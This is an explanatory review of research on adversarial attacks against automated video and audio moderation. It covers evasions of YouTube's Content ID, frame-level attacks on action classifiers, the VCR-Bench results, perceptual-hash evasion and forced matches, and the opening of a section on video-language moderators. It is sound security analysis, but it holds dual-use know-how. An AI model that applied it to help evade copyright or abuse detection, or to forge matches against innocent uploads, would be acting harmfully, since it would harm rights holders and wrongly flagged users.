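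The 2020 attack still evaded YouTube's copyright detection, but with worse average scores than the new attack. It scored 2.70 when 20% of its clips escaped detection and nearly 4 when 80% did, compared with 1.64 and 2.53 for the new attack. All the uploaded clips had already evaded the researchers' own imitation of the detector, so the clips that YouTube caught show how much less effective an attack can be against the real system.

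Duan and colleagues also played altered clips, without the originals, to 29 volunteers and asked whether anything sounded abnormal. Listeners who did not know the song answered "no" or "not sure" 81% of the time in one group and 70% in the other. The groups were small, and the first consisted of people who had already rated clips for the model. Rock was the hardest style to alter without listeners noticing.

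Two research teams, about two years apart, got altered music past YouTube's Content ID. The second result makes it unlikely that the first was due to a temporary fault. The teams used different songs and attack strengths, so their results don't show whether YouTube strengthened its detector in between. The newer figures are also four years old, and YouTube can change Content ID at any time without announcing it.

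### Content ID's video matching

Both studies altered audio, but Content ID also matches images. The brief literature search found no published attack on its image matching. Kazempourradi and colleagues attacked video fingerprinting methods in 2026, but only those with public code.

Saadatpanah and colleagues extend their argument about fingerprints to video. Their example is an experimental piracy detector that tracks objects entering and leaving the picture, and they note that other researchers had already made object detectors report objects that were not there. They did not test such an attack on a video fingerprint, and nothing suggests that Content ID works by tracking objects.

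The lack of a published attack is weak evidence that the video matching is secure. Researchers attacking the music matching could practise on a published method that turned out to be similar enough to the real one. For video, an outsider would have to guess which published method to use as a substitute, and a failed attack might only mean that the guess was wrong.

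## Laboratory attacks on open video classifiers

Researchers who tested Google's labelling service and Content ID could see only the systems' outputs. An open model allows white-box attacks, which use the model's internal parameters, and laboratories can repeat them on thousands of videos. Most of this work targets action recognition, in which a model names what someone in a short clip is doing, such as "juggling balls" or "ironing". The clips usually come from three public collections: UCF-101 (13,320 clips of 101 actions), HMDB-51 (about 7,000 clips of 51 actions) and the much larger Kinetics-400 (400 actions).

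Papers published between 2018 and 2022 introduced the main kinds of attack. Newer models have replaced the ones they attacked, so the reported success rates are out of date, but the mechanisms still apply.

### Concentrating the change in a few frames

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, set out to fool a classifier by altering as few frames as possible. Their attack is white-box. If X is the video, E is the change to it and E_t is the part of the change that falls in frame t, the attack looks for the E that minimises

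λ · Σ_t ‖E_t‖₂ − loss(X + E)

The loss is high when the model gives the wrong label, so subtracting it favours changes that cause errors. The other term, the l2,1 penalty, adds up the size of the change in each frame, measured as the square root of the sum of the frame's squared pixel changes. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The l2,1 penalty is lower when a change of a given overall size is concentrated in a few frames. A change of size 4 in one frame and a change of size 1 in each of 16 frames both have an l2 norm of 4 over the whole video, but the l2,1 penalty is 4 for the first and 16 for the second.

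Wei and colleagues tested the attack on 40-frame clips from UCF-101. Altering eight frames changed the label of every clip, altering four changed 91.8% of labels, and altering one changed 59.7%. The fewer frames the attack altered, the more it had to change each one. The researchers' measure of visibility was about 28 times as high when one frame was altered as when all 40 were, although they judged that viewers still could not see the difference.

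### How a change spreads from one frame to others

When a system averages frame scores that cannot go above 1, altering one frame has little effect on the result. Many video classifiers combine information from different frames before they compute any score, so the effect of altering one frame is not limited in this way.

The network that Wei and colleagues attacked used a recurrent layer, which processes frames in order and keeps a running memory. An error in an early frame enters the memory and affects what the layer computes for later frames. When the researchers altered only the first eight frames, the model also mislabelled later, unaltered frames. The effect can fade, though. In one of their four published examples, the model labelled the last four frames correctly again.

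They also compared recurrent networks with a version that averaged the results for single frames. When the attack added noise to only the first half of each clip, it changed every label for the two recurrent designs with the longest memory and 87.3% of labels for the averaging version. Averaging helped, but an attacker can fool a recurrent model by altering far fewer than half the frames.

Other models mix frames through convolution, which computes each feature from a short window of neighbouring frames. With a window of three frames, a change to frame 20 affects the first layer's output at positions 19 to 21 and the second layer's at positions 18 to 22. After ten such layers, the change affects 21 positions. In models that use attention, every frame's features can draw on those of every other frame, so a change can spread across the whole clip in one layer.

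Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Just One Moment*, used this in a white-box attack on convolutional models that changed a single frame. They took 4,000 Kinetics-400 videos, fed each model 32 frames per video, and adjusted one frame's pixels step by step in the direction that raised the model's error. The table shows how many labels the attack changed for three models, at two limits on how much any pixel could change.

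| Model | Limit of 2 grey levels | Limit of 8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| I3D | 83% | 99% |
| SlowFast | 73% | 96% |
| ir-CSN | 60% | 91% |

In I3D and SlowFast, every fourth frame was far more sensitive to attack than its neighbours, and Hwang and colleagues traced this to the models' design. To save computation, I3D's early layers reduce 32 frames to eight sets of features. Its first layer processes windows of five frames, with about 59% of the total weight on the fifth. SlowFast has two branches, one using all 32 frames and the other only every fourth frame, and the eight frames that feed both branches were the sensitive ones. The ir-CSN model treats all frames alike in its early layers and had no such pattern, but attacking even its least sensitive frame, with a limit of 16 grey levels, changed 75.4% of labels.

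Fifteen volunteers watched pairs of clips and said whether they noticed a difference. They reported one less often for attacked clips than for pairs of identical clips, which means they were guessing. When they saw the altered frame as a still picture, they easily found the stronger changes. The altered frame is a slightly noisy copy of its neighbours, so the volunteers' failure to notice it in motion does not carry over to the unrelated pictures that the University of Washington team inserted into videos submitted to Google's service.

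This attack alters one of the 32 frames that reach the model, so someone who alters an uploaded file would also need the service to sample that frame. Hwang and colleagues partly removed this requirement by repeating a fixed pattern in several frames of every 32, so that the attack did not depend on where the model's clip began. The pattern changed more than 70% of labels on I3D and SlowFast, the two models with regularly spaced sensitive frames, but it needed pixel changes of 32 grey levels or more.

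### Added frames, flicker and new colours

Unlike the attacks described so far, the one in *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2019) leaves the original footage unchanged. It adds a few frames at the end with text such as "thanks for watching" and puts noise only in those frames. Viewers expect a closing card and are unlikely to look at it closely. The objective has the same form as that of Wei and colleagues, a penalty on the size of the change minus the model's loss, but E is zero outside the added frames. With full access to a model and separate noise for each video, the attack changed 95% to 100% of labels on UCF-101.

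Chen and colleagues also looked for one set of closing frames that would work on any video, by summing the loss over many videos. On one model, P3D, these frames changed 98.4% of labels, while universal noise in the original frames changed only 20.7%. The closing frames were less effective on other models, changing 47.1% of labels for a recurrent network and only 2.3% for one version of I3D on the smaller HMDB-51 dataset.

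The paper describes the attack as transferring well between models, but its results are mixed. Noise built on five models and tried on a sixth succeeded between 2.0% and 77.6% of the time, depending on which model was left out. Noise in the original frames did worse, with no success on four of the six models. Four of the six were also weak targets, classifying fewer than 60% of UCF-101 clips correctly before any attack.

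The clips in these tests were about a second long, so the added frames made up a noticeable part of the model's input. In a ten-minute upload sampled once a second, a one-second closing card would be one of the 600 frames.

In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) added one red, one green and one blue offset to every pixel in a frame, and varied these offsets from frame to frame. For a 90-frame clip, the attacker chooses only 270 numbers. The objective adds two penalties to the model's error, one for the size of the colour shifts and one for how abruptly they change over time, because viewers notice sudden flicker more than slow drift.

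The attack is white-box. With a separate pattern for each video, it fooled I3D every time, with an average shift of 1% of the brightness range. A single pattern used on all videos fooled I3D in 93% of cases, or 83% when the pattern was not aligned with the start of the clip. These universal patterns were visible, with average shifts of more than 15% of the range.

Random switching between the darkest and brightest shifts allowed for the universal pattern changed 48% of I3D's labels. The calculated pattern's 93% is therefore only about twice what strong random flicker achieves. Pony and colleagues also played their patterns through a coloured light bulb in a room while a camera filmed someone ironing, and the model's label changed while the pattern was running.

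*StyleFool* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes a black-box attack that needs much less access, using only the model's top label and its confidence score. The attack first uses style transfer to give the video the colours and textures of another picture, chosen for its similar colours so that the result looks natural. It also tries to preserve the content and keep consecutive frames consistent. If the label does not change, the attack makes further small adjustments, guided by the model's scores.

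The attack succeeded every time within a limit of 300,000 queries, in tests on 100 videos from each of UCF-101 and HMDB-51 with two target models. When any wrong label would do, half of the restyled videos fooled the model without further changes, and the attack used about 1,500 to 6,600 queries on average. Forcing a particular wrong label took 24,000 to 65,000 queries. This many queries would be impractical against a service that returns no score and reacts to repeated uploads, but restyling that works without further queries avoids the problem.

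### Searching for sensitive frames and regions

Later black-box attacks try to reduce the number of queries. Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents with reinforcement learning. One selects frames, and the other selects a large patch in each of those frames, then a smaller patch inside it. The attack adds noise, blur or dead pixels there and queries the model for a new score. Both agents are rewarded when confidence in the correct label falls, and the first is also rewarded for selecting few frames. Once the label has changed, the attack removes every alteration it can without restoring the correct label.

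Across four older models and two collections of clips, the new attack succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases. Its gain over earlier attacks is mainly in efficiency, although the paper presents it as a higher success rate. On the TSM model with HMDB-51 clips, the best earlier attack succeeded every time and needed 1,529 queries on average. The dead-pixel version of the new attack succeeded in 90% of cases with 600 queries and an average pixel change about half as large. On the C3D model with UCF-101 clips, two of the new attack's three versions changed the pixels more than that earlier attack.

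Mixture-of-experts models, a newer design, can be attacked through their router, a small network that saves computation by selecting which of several specialised networks to use for each video. In *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked the router with full knowledge of the model, which had been trained on attacked videos to make it harder to fool. After a standard attack on the router, the model still classified more than 42% of videos correctly. Another attack steered each video towards the expert the router rated lowest and set the step size separately for each frame. It lowered accuracy by nearly 24 percentage points more.

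### VCR-Bench: many models under one test

These results are hard to compare because each paper used its own models, clips and limits. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared test with 30 classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences. Its software samples frames from each video in a fixed way, runs the attack and records whether the label changed, how visible the alteration to the video was and how long the attack took.

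The published results use 100 randomly chosen videos from Kinetics-400. White-box attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 and ran for 20 steps, while black-box attacks ran for 200. The table covers eight of the 19 models with published results and gives each model's average over the attacks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 80.0% | 49.5% | 40.4% |
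| TSM | 63.1% | 54.9% | 28.5% |
| TSM with non-local blocks | 62.6% | 64.2% | 22.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.1% | 66.0% | 28.6% |
| UniFormer | 76.5% | 68.4% | 24.2% |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 27.0% |
| VideoMAE | 76.7% | 69.1% | 23.7% |
| R(2+1)D | 47.0% | 76.9% | 10.8% |

TAdaFormer and R(2+1)D mark the two ends of the range, and twelve of the 19 models have attack success rates between 60% and 70%. The columns are linked by

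robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

UniFormerV2, the most accurate model on untouched videos, has a robust accuracy of 0.867 × 0.311, or 27.0%. TSM is far less accurate on untouched videos but loses a smaller share of its accuracy under attack, so its robust accuracy is slightly higher. Robust accuracy is the more useful measure for an operator who wants correct labels under attack, while the attack success rate better measures how much an attack achieves against a given model.

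The averages also combine very different results for individual attacks. Before any defence was applied, five of the seven attacks with separate results changed between 87% and 93% of labels across the models, and the other two changed about 10% and 13%. A competent white-box attacker's success rate is therefore likely to be closer to 90% than to the averages in the table.

Plinskiy and colleagues conclude that robustness depends less on a model's broad type, size or clean accuracy than on how it combines evidence over time. Some pairs of models in their results support the first claim. UniFormerV2 is ten points more accurate than UniFormer and just as easy to attack, and VideoMAEv2 is only three points harder to attack than VideoMAE. The best comparison for the second claim is between two versions of TSM. The basic version passes part of each frame's features to neighbouring frames. Adding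 non-local blocks, which let every position in every frame influence every other, raises the attack success rate by nine points and barely changes clean accuracy.

There is less evidence about which ways of combining frames help. The benchmark's explanation for TAdaFormer's low attack success rate is that the model adapts how it combines frames to each video. But TAdaFormer differs from the other models in many ways, and nobody has tested it with only that feature switched off. TSN, which scores frames separately and averages the results, had the third-lowest attack success rate, at 58.4%. That fits the argument that averaging limits the spread of a change, but averaging is nearly the opposite of what TAdaFormer does.

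TAdaFormer labelled about 80 of the 100 videos correctly, and with so small a sample, its success rate under a single attack has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Averaging over several attacks narrows this only partly, since they all use the same videos. TAdaFormer's lead over the middle of the field is probably real, but gaps of two or three points mean little. The attacks on TAdaFormer also used an average of 18.9 steps, close to the limit for white-box attacks, so some may have failed because they ran out of steps, and a higher limit could reduce its lead.

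### From action labels to the labels platforms use

A hundred videos can cover at most a quarter of the 400 actions in Kinetics-400, and none of those labels indicates whether a video infringes copyright or breaks a platform's rules. Similarly, UCF-101 has a "Punch" label, but a moderation system has to tell a boxing match from an assault. Action recognition usually has one correct label per clip out of many, while a violence filter makes a yes-or-no decision using a threshold that its operator can change. Attack success rates on one task are therefore only a rough guide to those on the other.

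In *CivicBench*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that judge whether a video is AI-generated, a decision that some platforms make. They collected 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real clips of speeches, briefings, legislatures and protests. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 5% of real videos. Changing each pixel by at most one grey level, an eighth of the usual laboratory limit, made detectors not built to resist attacks miss nearly every generated clip. Changes of the same size made four detectors flag nearly every real clip tested. These results suggest that the weakness is not limited to action recognition.

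Cakiroglu and colleagues explain the differences between detectors by comparing margin with reach. The margin is how far a clip's score lies from the threshold, and the reach is how far an attack of a given strength can move the score. A clip keeps its label as long as its margin exceeds the reach. In their tests the reach grew almost in proportion to the allowed pixel change, so dividing the margin by the reach at one grey level gives roughly the number of grey levels needed to change a clip's label. For a typical generated clip, one ordinary detector required a change of 0.08 grey levels, far less than the smallest possible change to a pixel. Detectors built on an image network trained to resist attacks required between 5.3 and 8.4.

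The comparison also explains why a strict threshold, which protects innocent uploads, makes evasion easier: it leaves harmful videos with a smaller margin.

### Whether perturbations survive re-encoding

Most of the attacks above worked on frames passed directly from the attack program to the model. Platforms re-encode video before classifying it, which discards fine detail, including much adversarial noise. Such a loss may have occurred in the 2017 tests of Google's service.

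Video codecs store most frames as differences from earlier ones, so adversarial noise that appears in one frame and vanishes in the next takes extra space, and an encoder at a low bitrate will probably drop some of it. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that adversarial perturbations are sensitive to frame order, while recognition of clean videos is not. A platform that converts the frame rate, or samples different frames from those the attacker expected, might weaken an attack in the same way.

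In experiments, compression reduces adversarial perturbations, though unevenly. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) tested three attacks on face photographs compressed to 512 or 1,024 bytes. Conventional formats removed much more of the perturbation at the smaller size, and JPEG 2000 was the most effective in almost every case. With neural compression, size made almost no difference, and one neural network left more of the perturbation than any other method. The tests used still images, so they cannot show what a video codec would do.

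*Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025), by Cao and colleagues at the National University of Singapore and the University of New South Wales, describes an attack on video-language models that succeeded in 84% to 97% of cases on average. Re-encoding the videos at a lower resolution, as a platform might do on upload, cut its success by 48 percentage points. Much of its effectiveness remained, even though its published objective does not account for compression. The test changed the resolution and the encoding together, so it does not separate their effects.

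An attacker can prepare for compression. The method in *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020), a paper on fooling detectors of faked faces, chooses the altered picture x that maximises

the average of F(t(x)) over many transformations t

where F is the detector's score for the wrong answer and each t is a kind of processing the picture may go through, such as resizing. Noise that works only on the untouched picture scores badly on this average, so the search favours changes that survive processing. The attacker does not need the platform's exact settings if the range of transformations is wide enough to include something similar. The price is usually a stronger change or a lower success rate, because one perturbation has to work under many conditions.

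Colour shifts across a whole frame contain no fine detail, so compression should remove less of them than of pixel noise. The light-bulb experiment is consistent with this, since the pattern still worked after passing through a room and a camera. Restyled videos may also survive compression better. Half of them needed no added noise, but those tests did not include a platform's encoder.

Compression can also make a system look safer than it is. Some detectors of AI-generated video use the codec's motion vectors, which record where each block came from in an earlier frame. Researchers cannot calculate gradients through the codec, so the standard white-box attack fails against these detectors. Cakiroglu and colleagues instead searched for changes by running the real codec, and found that these detectors were also vulnerable. They calculated that when every pixel may change by one grey level,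 only 5% to 11% of blocks are certain to keep the same motion vector.

VCR-Bench includes JPEG compression among its defences, but its published results have no figures for it, and JPEG compresses each frame separately. The success rates for the 19 models in its results therefore describe attacks in which the altered frames reach the classifier unchanged.

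## Laboratory tests of copy detection

In most laboratory tests of copy detection, a program randomly crops, recolours or adds overlays to known videos, and a system does well if it still finds the originals. These edits resemble what ordinary users do. Someone trying to evade a detector would instead look for a change that defeats it, and only a few recent studies test the same fingerprints against both kinds of change.

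### The 2023 Video Similarity Challenge

From December 2022 to April 2023, Meta ran the Video Similarity Challenge, a research contest. The organisers, Pizzi and colleagues, wanted to imitate the search problem of a large platform, where most uploads match nothing. Entrants received about 40,000 reference videos, and in the final round they had to search these for matches to 8,015 new videos, only 1,840 of which contained copied footage. The organisers also added pairs of different videos that look almost alike, such as clips of different cyclists passing the same spot.

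A program made each copy by cutting a passage from a reference video, inserting it into another video and applying two to five kinds of edit. Some edits were simple, such as colour changes, blur, captions, emoji, cropping, rotation and changes of speed. Others imitated a grid of callers in a video conference, a screenshot on social media, or a shaky phone recording of a screen. A few edits appeared only in the final round, so that entrants could not tailor their systems to them. The organisers removed all sound, so the contest tested only visual detection.

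In the detection track, entrants could submit an average of one descriptor per second of video, each with at most 512 numbers. The organisers' server compared the descriptors and scored each match by the highest similarity between any frame of the upload and any frame of the reference, so a single pair of frames could decide the result. In the localisation track, entrants also had to say when the copied passage started and ended in both videos.

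Both tracks used a score called micro-average precision. The organisers put all of a system's reported matches, for every upload, into one list with the most confident first, and calculated

μAP = Σ_i P(i) · [R(i) − R(i−1)]

P(i) is the share of the first i matches that are correct, and R(i) is the share of all true copies found among them. Suppose there are three true copies and the list runs correct, wrong, correct, correct. R rises at positions 1, 3 and 4, where P is 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the score is the average of those three values, 0.81. A false match with high confidence lowers P at every correct match below it.

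| Track | WeChat CV | Friendship First | LINE CVL | Organisers' SSCD baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 87.2% | 85.1% | 83.6% | 60.5% |
| Localisation | 91.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% | 44.1% |

The winning team, WeChat CV, trained a larger network in the same way as SSCD. Its software detected frames that contained several pictures, such as a grid of callers, and computed a separate descriptor for each part. For localisation, the team built a table of similarities between all pairs of frames from the two videos. A network pretrained on photographs then classified the pattern in the table as showing shared footage or not. The last step fitted a straight line through the strongest matches and dropped those off the line. WeChat CV was the only leading team that scored higher in localisation than in detection, probably because these checks removed many false matches.

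The leading teams had the most trouble with edits that mixed frames from several videos or added or removed part of the picture. Speed changes were among the easiest to handle because every team compared single frames. That result holds for random edits, but Fojcik and Syga (2025), in *Counteracting temporal attacks in Video Copy Detection*, found that edits aimed at the frames a system samples do far more damage.

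### What the winning score left out

Two of the three leading teams, including the winner, also trained a classifier to recognise edited videos, and their systems treated any upload that looked unedited as original. This worked because the editing program had altered every copy in the contest. Pizzi and colleagues say the method exploits a bias in the data and is unrealistic for practical use.

Fojcik and Syga gave the contest's winning system exact copies of 100 reference videos, and it recognised none of them. An operator could easily fix this gap by adding a cryptographic hash, which would find such copies as long as the files were identical. But the test shows how much a high contest score can depend on the way the organisers made the copies.

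Scores on other collections have since risen close to the maximum. *VCSL* (2022) and *VCDB* (2014) are public collections of copies made by users. *MatchLM2Lite* (2026) reports scores of 99.0 and 99.3 out of 100 on them for a large multimodal model that compares two videos directly. A much smaller model, trained to imitate the large one, scored about 98.7 and 97.2. The copies predate both models, so nobody could have made them to evade these models. The scores show that software can recognise almost all the copies that users made in the past, but they don't measure how well it resists someone who studies it first.

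### Eight fingerprints on the same clips

In October 2026 Kazempourradi and colleagues published a comparison that includes both ordinary edits and deliberate attacks. They work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops software for tracing where content comes from but developed none of the methods they tested. They chose only methods with publicly available code, and left out PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash for finding abuse imagery, because its licence covers only child-safety work. The results therefore don't cover any proprietary system, and Content ID may behave quite differently.

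The video tests covered eight fingerprints. Two were vPDQ and TMK+PDQF, and two came from the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open standard that gives each video a code of 64 or 256 bits. The other four used the image networks SSCD and DINOv2-S, each in two ways. The frame-by-frame version compares single frames and looks for matches with the same time shift. The averaged version combines all the frame descriptors into one list of numbers per clip and compares those lists.

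The collection held 443 five-second clips, most of them from four freely licensed short films. The researchers copied 120 of these clips and used the other 323 as distractors. They made one unedited copy and 24 edited copies of each of the 120 clips, which gave 3,000 uploads to identify.

The "inserted" edit differs from the insertion attack on Google's labelling service, which replaced single frames with unrelated pictures. Here the researchers placed a 2.5-second excerpt from a registered clip in five seconds of another clip, as in a compilation. If the result ran for 7.5 seconds, the copied footage made up a third of it.

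In the table, "ranked first" means that the true original scored higher than every other clip in the collection. "Detected" means that its score also passed a threshold, which the researchers set so that 1% of clips outside the collection would produce a false match. The last column gives the actual false match rate when they tested other clips.

| Method | Inserted excerpt ranked first | All copies ranked first | All copies detected | False matches |
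|---|---|---|---|---|
| vPDQ | 34% | 63% | 58% | 3.2% |
| TMK+PDQF | 58% | 78% | 63% | 6.6% |
| ISCC, 64 bits | 33% | 73% | 62% | 6.2% |
| ISCC, 256 bits | 58% | 80% | 65% | 6.8% |
| DINOv2-S, frame by frame | 53% | 87% | 44% | 6.2% |
| DINOv2-S, averaged | 96% | 95% | 55% | 3.2% |
| SSCD, frame by frame | 66% | 92% | 50% | 3.2% |
| SSCD, averaged | 95% | 96% | 54% | 3.6% |

### Why averaging finds the copy and then misses the threshold

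Averaging raised the share of inserted excerpts that SSCD ranked first from 66% to 95%. Kazempourradi and colleagues do not explain the gain, but one possible reason is that a 2.5-second excerpt sampled at one frame a second supplies only two or three frames. A frame-by-frame method must match each of these frames to a stored one, and they may come from slightly different moments than the frames stored for the original. In an average, two or three imperfect matches still move the result toward the correct video.

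Suppose the excerpt's descriptors average to a list r, which is also the registered clip's average, and the surrounding footage averages to an unrelated list h. If the excerpt fills a third of the upload, the upload's average is proportional to r + 2h, and its cosine similarity to the registered clip is

1 / √(1² + 2²) ≈ 0.45

Unrelated clips score near 0, so the registered clip ranks first. If the surrounding footage were in the collection, it would score 0.89 and rank first instead. The 95% result therefore suggests that the collection did not include the surrounding footage.

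The advantage also shrinks quickly in longer uploads. For a one-minute clip inside a ten-minute video, the same calculation gives 1/√(1² + 9²), or 0.11. To keep the benefit, an operator would have to average over short stretches of an upload and compare each one separately with the collection.

Averaging causes problems when the system must decide whether any match is good enough. Clips from the same film share characters, colours and style, so their averages resemble each other. Suppose an unregistered clip scores 0.5 against a registered clip from the same film. To reject it, the operator needs a threshold above 0.5. That threshold applies to every upload, so the inserted copy at 0.45 is also rejected, even though its true original ranked first among the candidates for that upload.

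This explains why averaged SSCD ranked 96% of all copies first but detected only 54%. The organisers of the 2023 contest saw a similar gap. When Pizzi and colleagues recalculated the detection scores with a measure that ranks matches separately for each upload, the SSCD baseline's score rose by 22.2 points.

The order of the methods in the "detected" column is uncertain. For averaged SSCD, the 95% interval runs from 52% to 78%. At a different threshold, which allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons, averaged SSCD detected 70% of copies, more than any other method. TMK+PDQF, which had led averaged SSCD by nine points at the original threshold, detected 64%.

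Frame-by-frame matching can also show where the copied passage is, which a single average for the whole clip cannot. The frame-by-frame versions of SSCD and DINOv2-S placed every 2.5-second excerpt within a second of its true position and recovered the boundaries of the inserted passages almost exactly. A moderator or copyright owner needs that information to check a claim.

### Why 1% became 3% to 7%

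The researchers set each threshold so that it wrongly matched five of 500 uploads that copied nothing in the collection. These uploads were 25 versions each of only 20 clips, and versions of the same clip tend to give the same result. On 500 further uploads, made from 20 other clips, the thresholds produced between 16 and 34 false matches. A single clip that wrongly matched in all its versions would produce a false-match rate of 5%.

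With so few source clips, the true false-match rates could be much higher or lower, and their 95% intervals reach as far as 17%. The detection rates depend on the same thresholds, so they are uncertain too. Kazempourradi and colleagues call these video results indicative. The smallest false-match rate they could measure was one in 10,000 comparisons, but a platform with millions of references needs a rate thousands of times lower.

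### Noise against the networks, edits against the hashes

Kazempourradi and colleagues ran a white-box attack on 30 registered video clips, adjusting the pixels of each frame step by step to move its descriptor away from the original's. They changed no pixel by more than 4 grey levels, half the usual laboratory limit. All 30 clips evaded both SSCD and DINOv2-S, whether the system averaged the frames or compared them one by one. With a sample of 30, the true success rate could be as low as about 90%.

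All four hashes (vPDQ, TMK+PDQF and both ISCC codes) still matched all 30 of the same altered clips, even when the researchers allowed changes of up to 8 grey levels. This is probably because the hashes discard fine detail before they compute anything. PDQ, for example, keeps only a picture's coarse patterns, so noise designed to mislead a neural network mostly disappears.

This tested only transfer, because nobody calculated noise against the video hashes themselves. The researchers did so for hashes of still pictures, using imitations of the hashes that let them calculate gradients. Of the altered pictures, 22% evaded PDQ at 2 grey levels and 97% did at 8. Every image network they tested failed on all the pictures at 2 grey levels. vPDQ applies PDQ to separate frames, so it would probably also be vulnerable to a direct attack, although PDQ appears harder to evade than the networks.

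Attacks on still images also succeed far more often when the attacker knows the system. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on eight neural perceptual hashes. Before a defence was added, white-box attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on average and black-box attacks 20.6%. Kazempourradi and colleagues saw a similar drop when they generated noise using three networks and tested it on others. The noise evaded the winner of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge, the still-image predecessor of the video contest, for only 10% of images, and it never evaded PDQ. An outsider attacking a closed system such as Content ID has only black-box access, which is a reason to expect much lower success than the white-box figures suggest.

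An attacker can also defeat the hashes without adding noise. Modest changes to the geometry of the picture, the kind users also make for innocent reasons, broke the typical match for all four. Frame-by-frame DINOv2-S failed just as early, while SSCD and the averaged version of DINOv2-S failed only at larger changes. By contrast, TMK+PDQF and the longer ISCC code still matched clips that played much faster, because the remaining frames kept their hashes, but the frame-by-frame networks lost the temporal alignment.

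Kazempourradi and colleagues conclude that no video fingerprint survived both a small geometric edit and a white-box attack. Their results suggest a reason to use a hash and a neural network together, because the noise that defeated the networks left the hashes intact, while the neural network SSCD tolerated stronger geometric edits than the hashes did. They did not test such a pair, or a copy with both kinds of change. They also do not report re-encoding the attacked clips, as a platform would, which might have weakened the noise.

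Their audio tests showed the same split. Noise aimed at CLAP, a network that describes the general character of a recording, made it miss all 60 tracks. Chromaprint, an open fingerprint that identifies particular recordings, still matched every one of those tracks, but slight changes in pitch or tempo evaded it. A rights holder who sets Content ID to require a match in both sound and pictures therefore lets an evader succeed by defeating either one.

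### Forcing a match

The researchers tested forced matches on still pictures. For each of 100 unrelated pictures, they chose a target from the collection of 98,985 and adjusted the picture's pixels until its fingerprint approached the target's. An attempt counted as a success only if the target became the best match in the collection and the score passed the threshold.

| Method | Largest pixel change, in grey levels | Forced matches |
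|---|---|---|
| 2021 challenge winner | 4 | 87% |
| 2021 challenge winner | 8 | 100% |
| SSCD | 4 | 60% |
| SSCD | 8 | 97% |
| DINOv2-S | 8 | 36% |
| ISCC | 16 | 4% |
| PDQ | 16 | 6% |

The best copy detectors were also the easiest to fool with forged matches. The 2021 winner found 75.5% of edited copies in the same collection, more than any other method, and SSCD found 71.2%, compared with 49.5% for PDQ. Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute both results to training that teaches these networks to give similar descriptors to heavily edited versions of a picture, which makes the similarity score change smoothly as the pixels change. This smoothness lets the network recognise edited copies, but it also lets an attacker work out which way to adjust each pixel. A hash made of 0s and 1s does not change smoothly, and a forger has to make most of its 256 bits match the target's.

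A stricter threshold would stop some of the forgeries and lower these figures. The forgery tests allowed one false match in a million comparisons, ten times the rate in the researchers' main setting.

They report no forged videos, but the difficulty of forging one would depend largely on the matching rule. The contest's detection track scores two videos by their best-matching pair of frames, so one forged frame could be enough to report a match. If a system also required a run of frames to line up in time, an attacker would have to forge a whole passage. A person reviewing the claim would see at once that the two videos have nothing in common, so forgery is most harmful where a match leads to automatic action.

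### Earlier attacks on PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

Research on attacking perceptual hashes began with still pictures. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020), in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, showed that tiny changes could give a picture exactly the same hash as an unrelated one, for nearly every type of hash they tried. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, found that perceptual hashes proposed for checking private messages on users' own devices did not resist evasion, and Imperial College London's *deephash not robust to detection avoidance* extends the finding to learned hashes. In 2021 Apple presented a plan to scan pictures on users' devices with its own hash, NeuralHash, and withdrew it after strong criticism. Researchers have since published both evasions and forced matches for PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash, according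 to the review in Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, found visibly different faces with identical NeuralHash values, so false matches can occur without tampering. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, report success rates close to 100% for both evasion and forced matches against PhotoDNA and conclude that it is unreliable for detecting illegal content.

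Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), however, found in *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms* that the same three hashes resist black-box evasion when the attacker may change the picture only moderately and submit only a realistic number of attempts. This is compatible with the white-box results because the two kinds of study assume different attackers. Which assumption fits depends on the hash. Anyone can read PDQ's code, and Deryck and colleagues mathematically described a function that gave the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images, so operators using either hash cannot count on attackers knowing nothing about its design.

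All of these attacks target single images. Their success rates do not show how often an attacker would succeed on enough frames to defeat a video matcher, because the frames of one video resemble each other, so an attack may work on all of them or on none.

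## Tests of video-language models as moderators

Video-language models are suited to judging new material, which copy detection cannot find, because an operator can state a rule in ordinary words instead of training a new classifier. Most research on their failures covers small open models. In laboratory tests, these models usually missed violent, criminal or pornographic clips that any viewer would notice.

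### From frames to an answer

A video-language model has three main parts (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025, *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*). A visual encoder turns each sampled frame into tokens, lists of numbers that each represent a small patch of the picture. A projector converts these tokens into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the visual tokens with the user's question and writes an answer.

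The language model accepts only a limited number of tokens, which the frames and the question have to share:

N × P + L ≤ B

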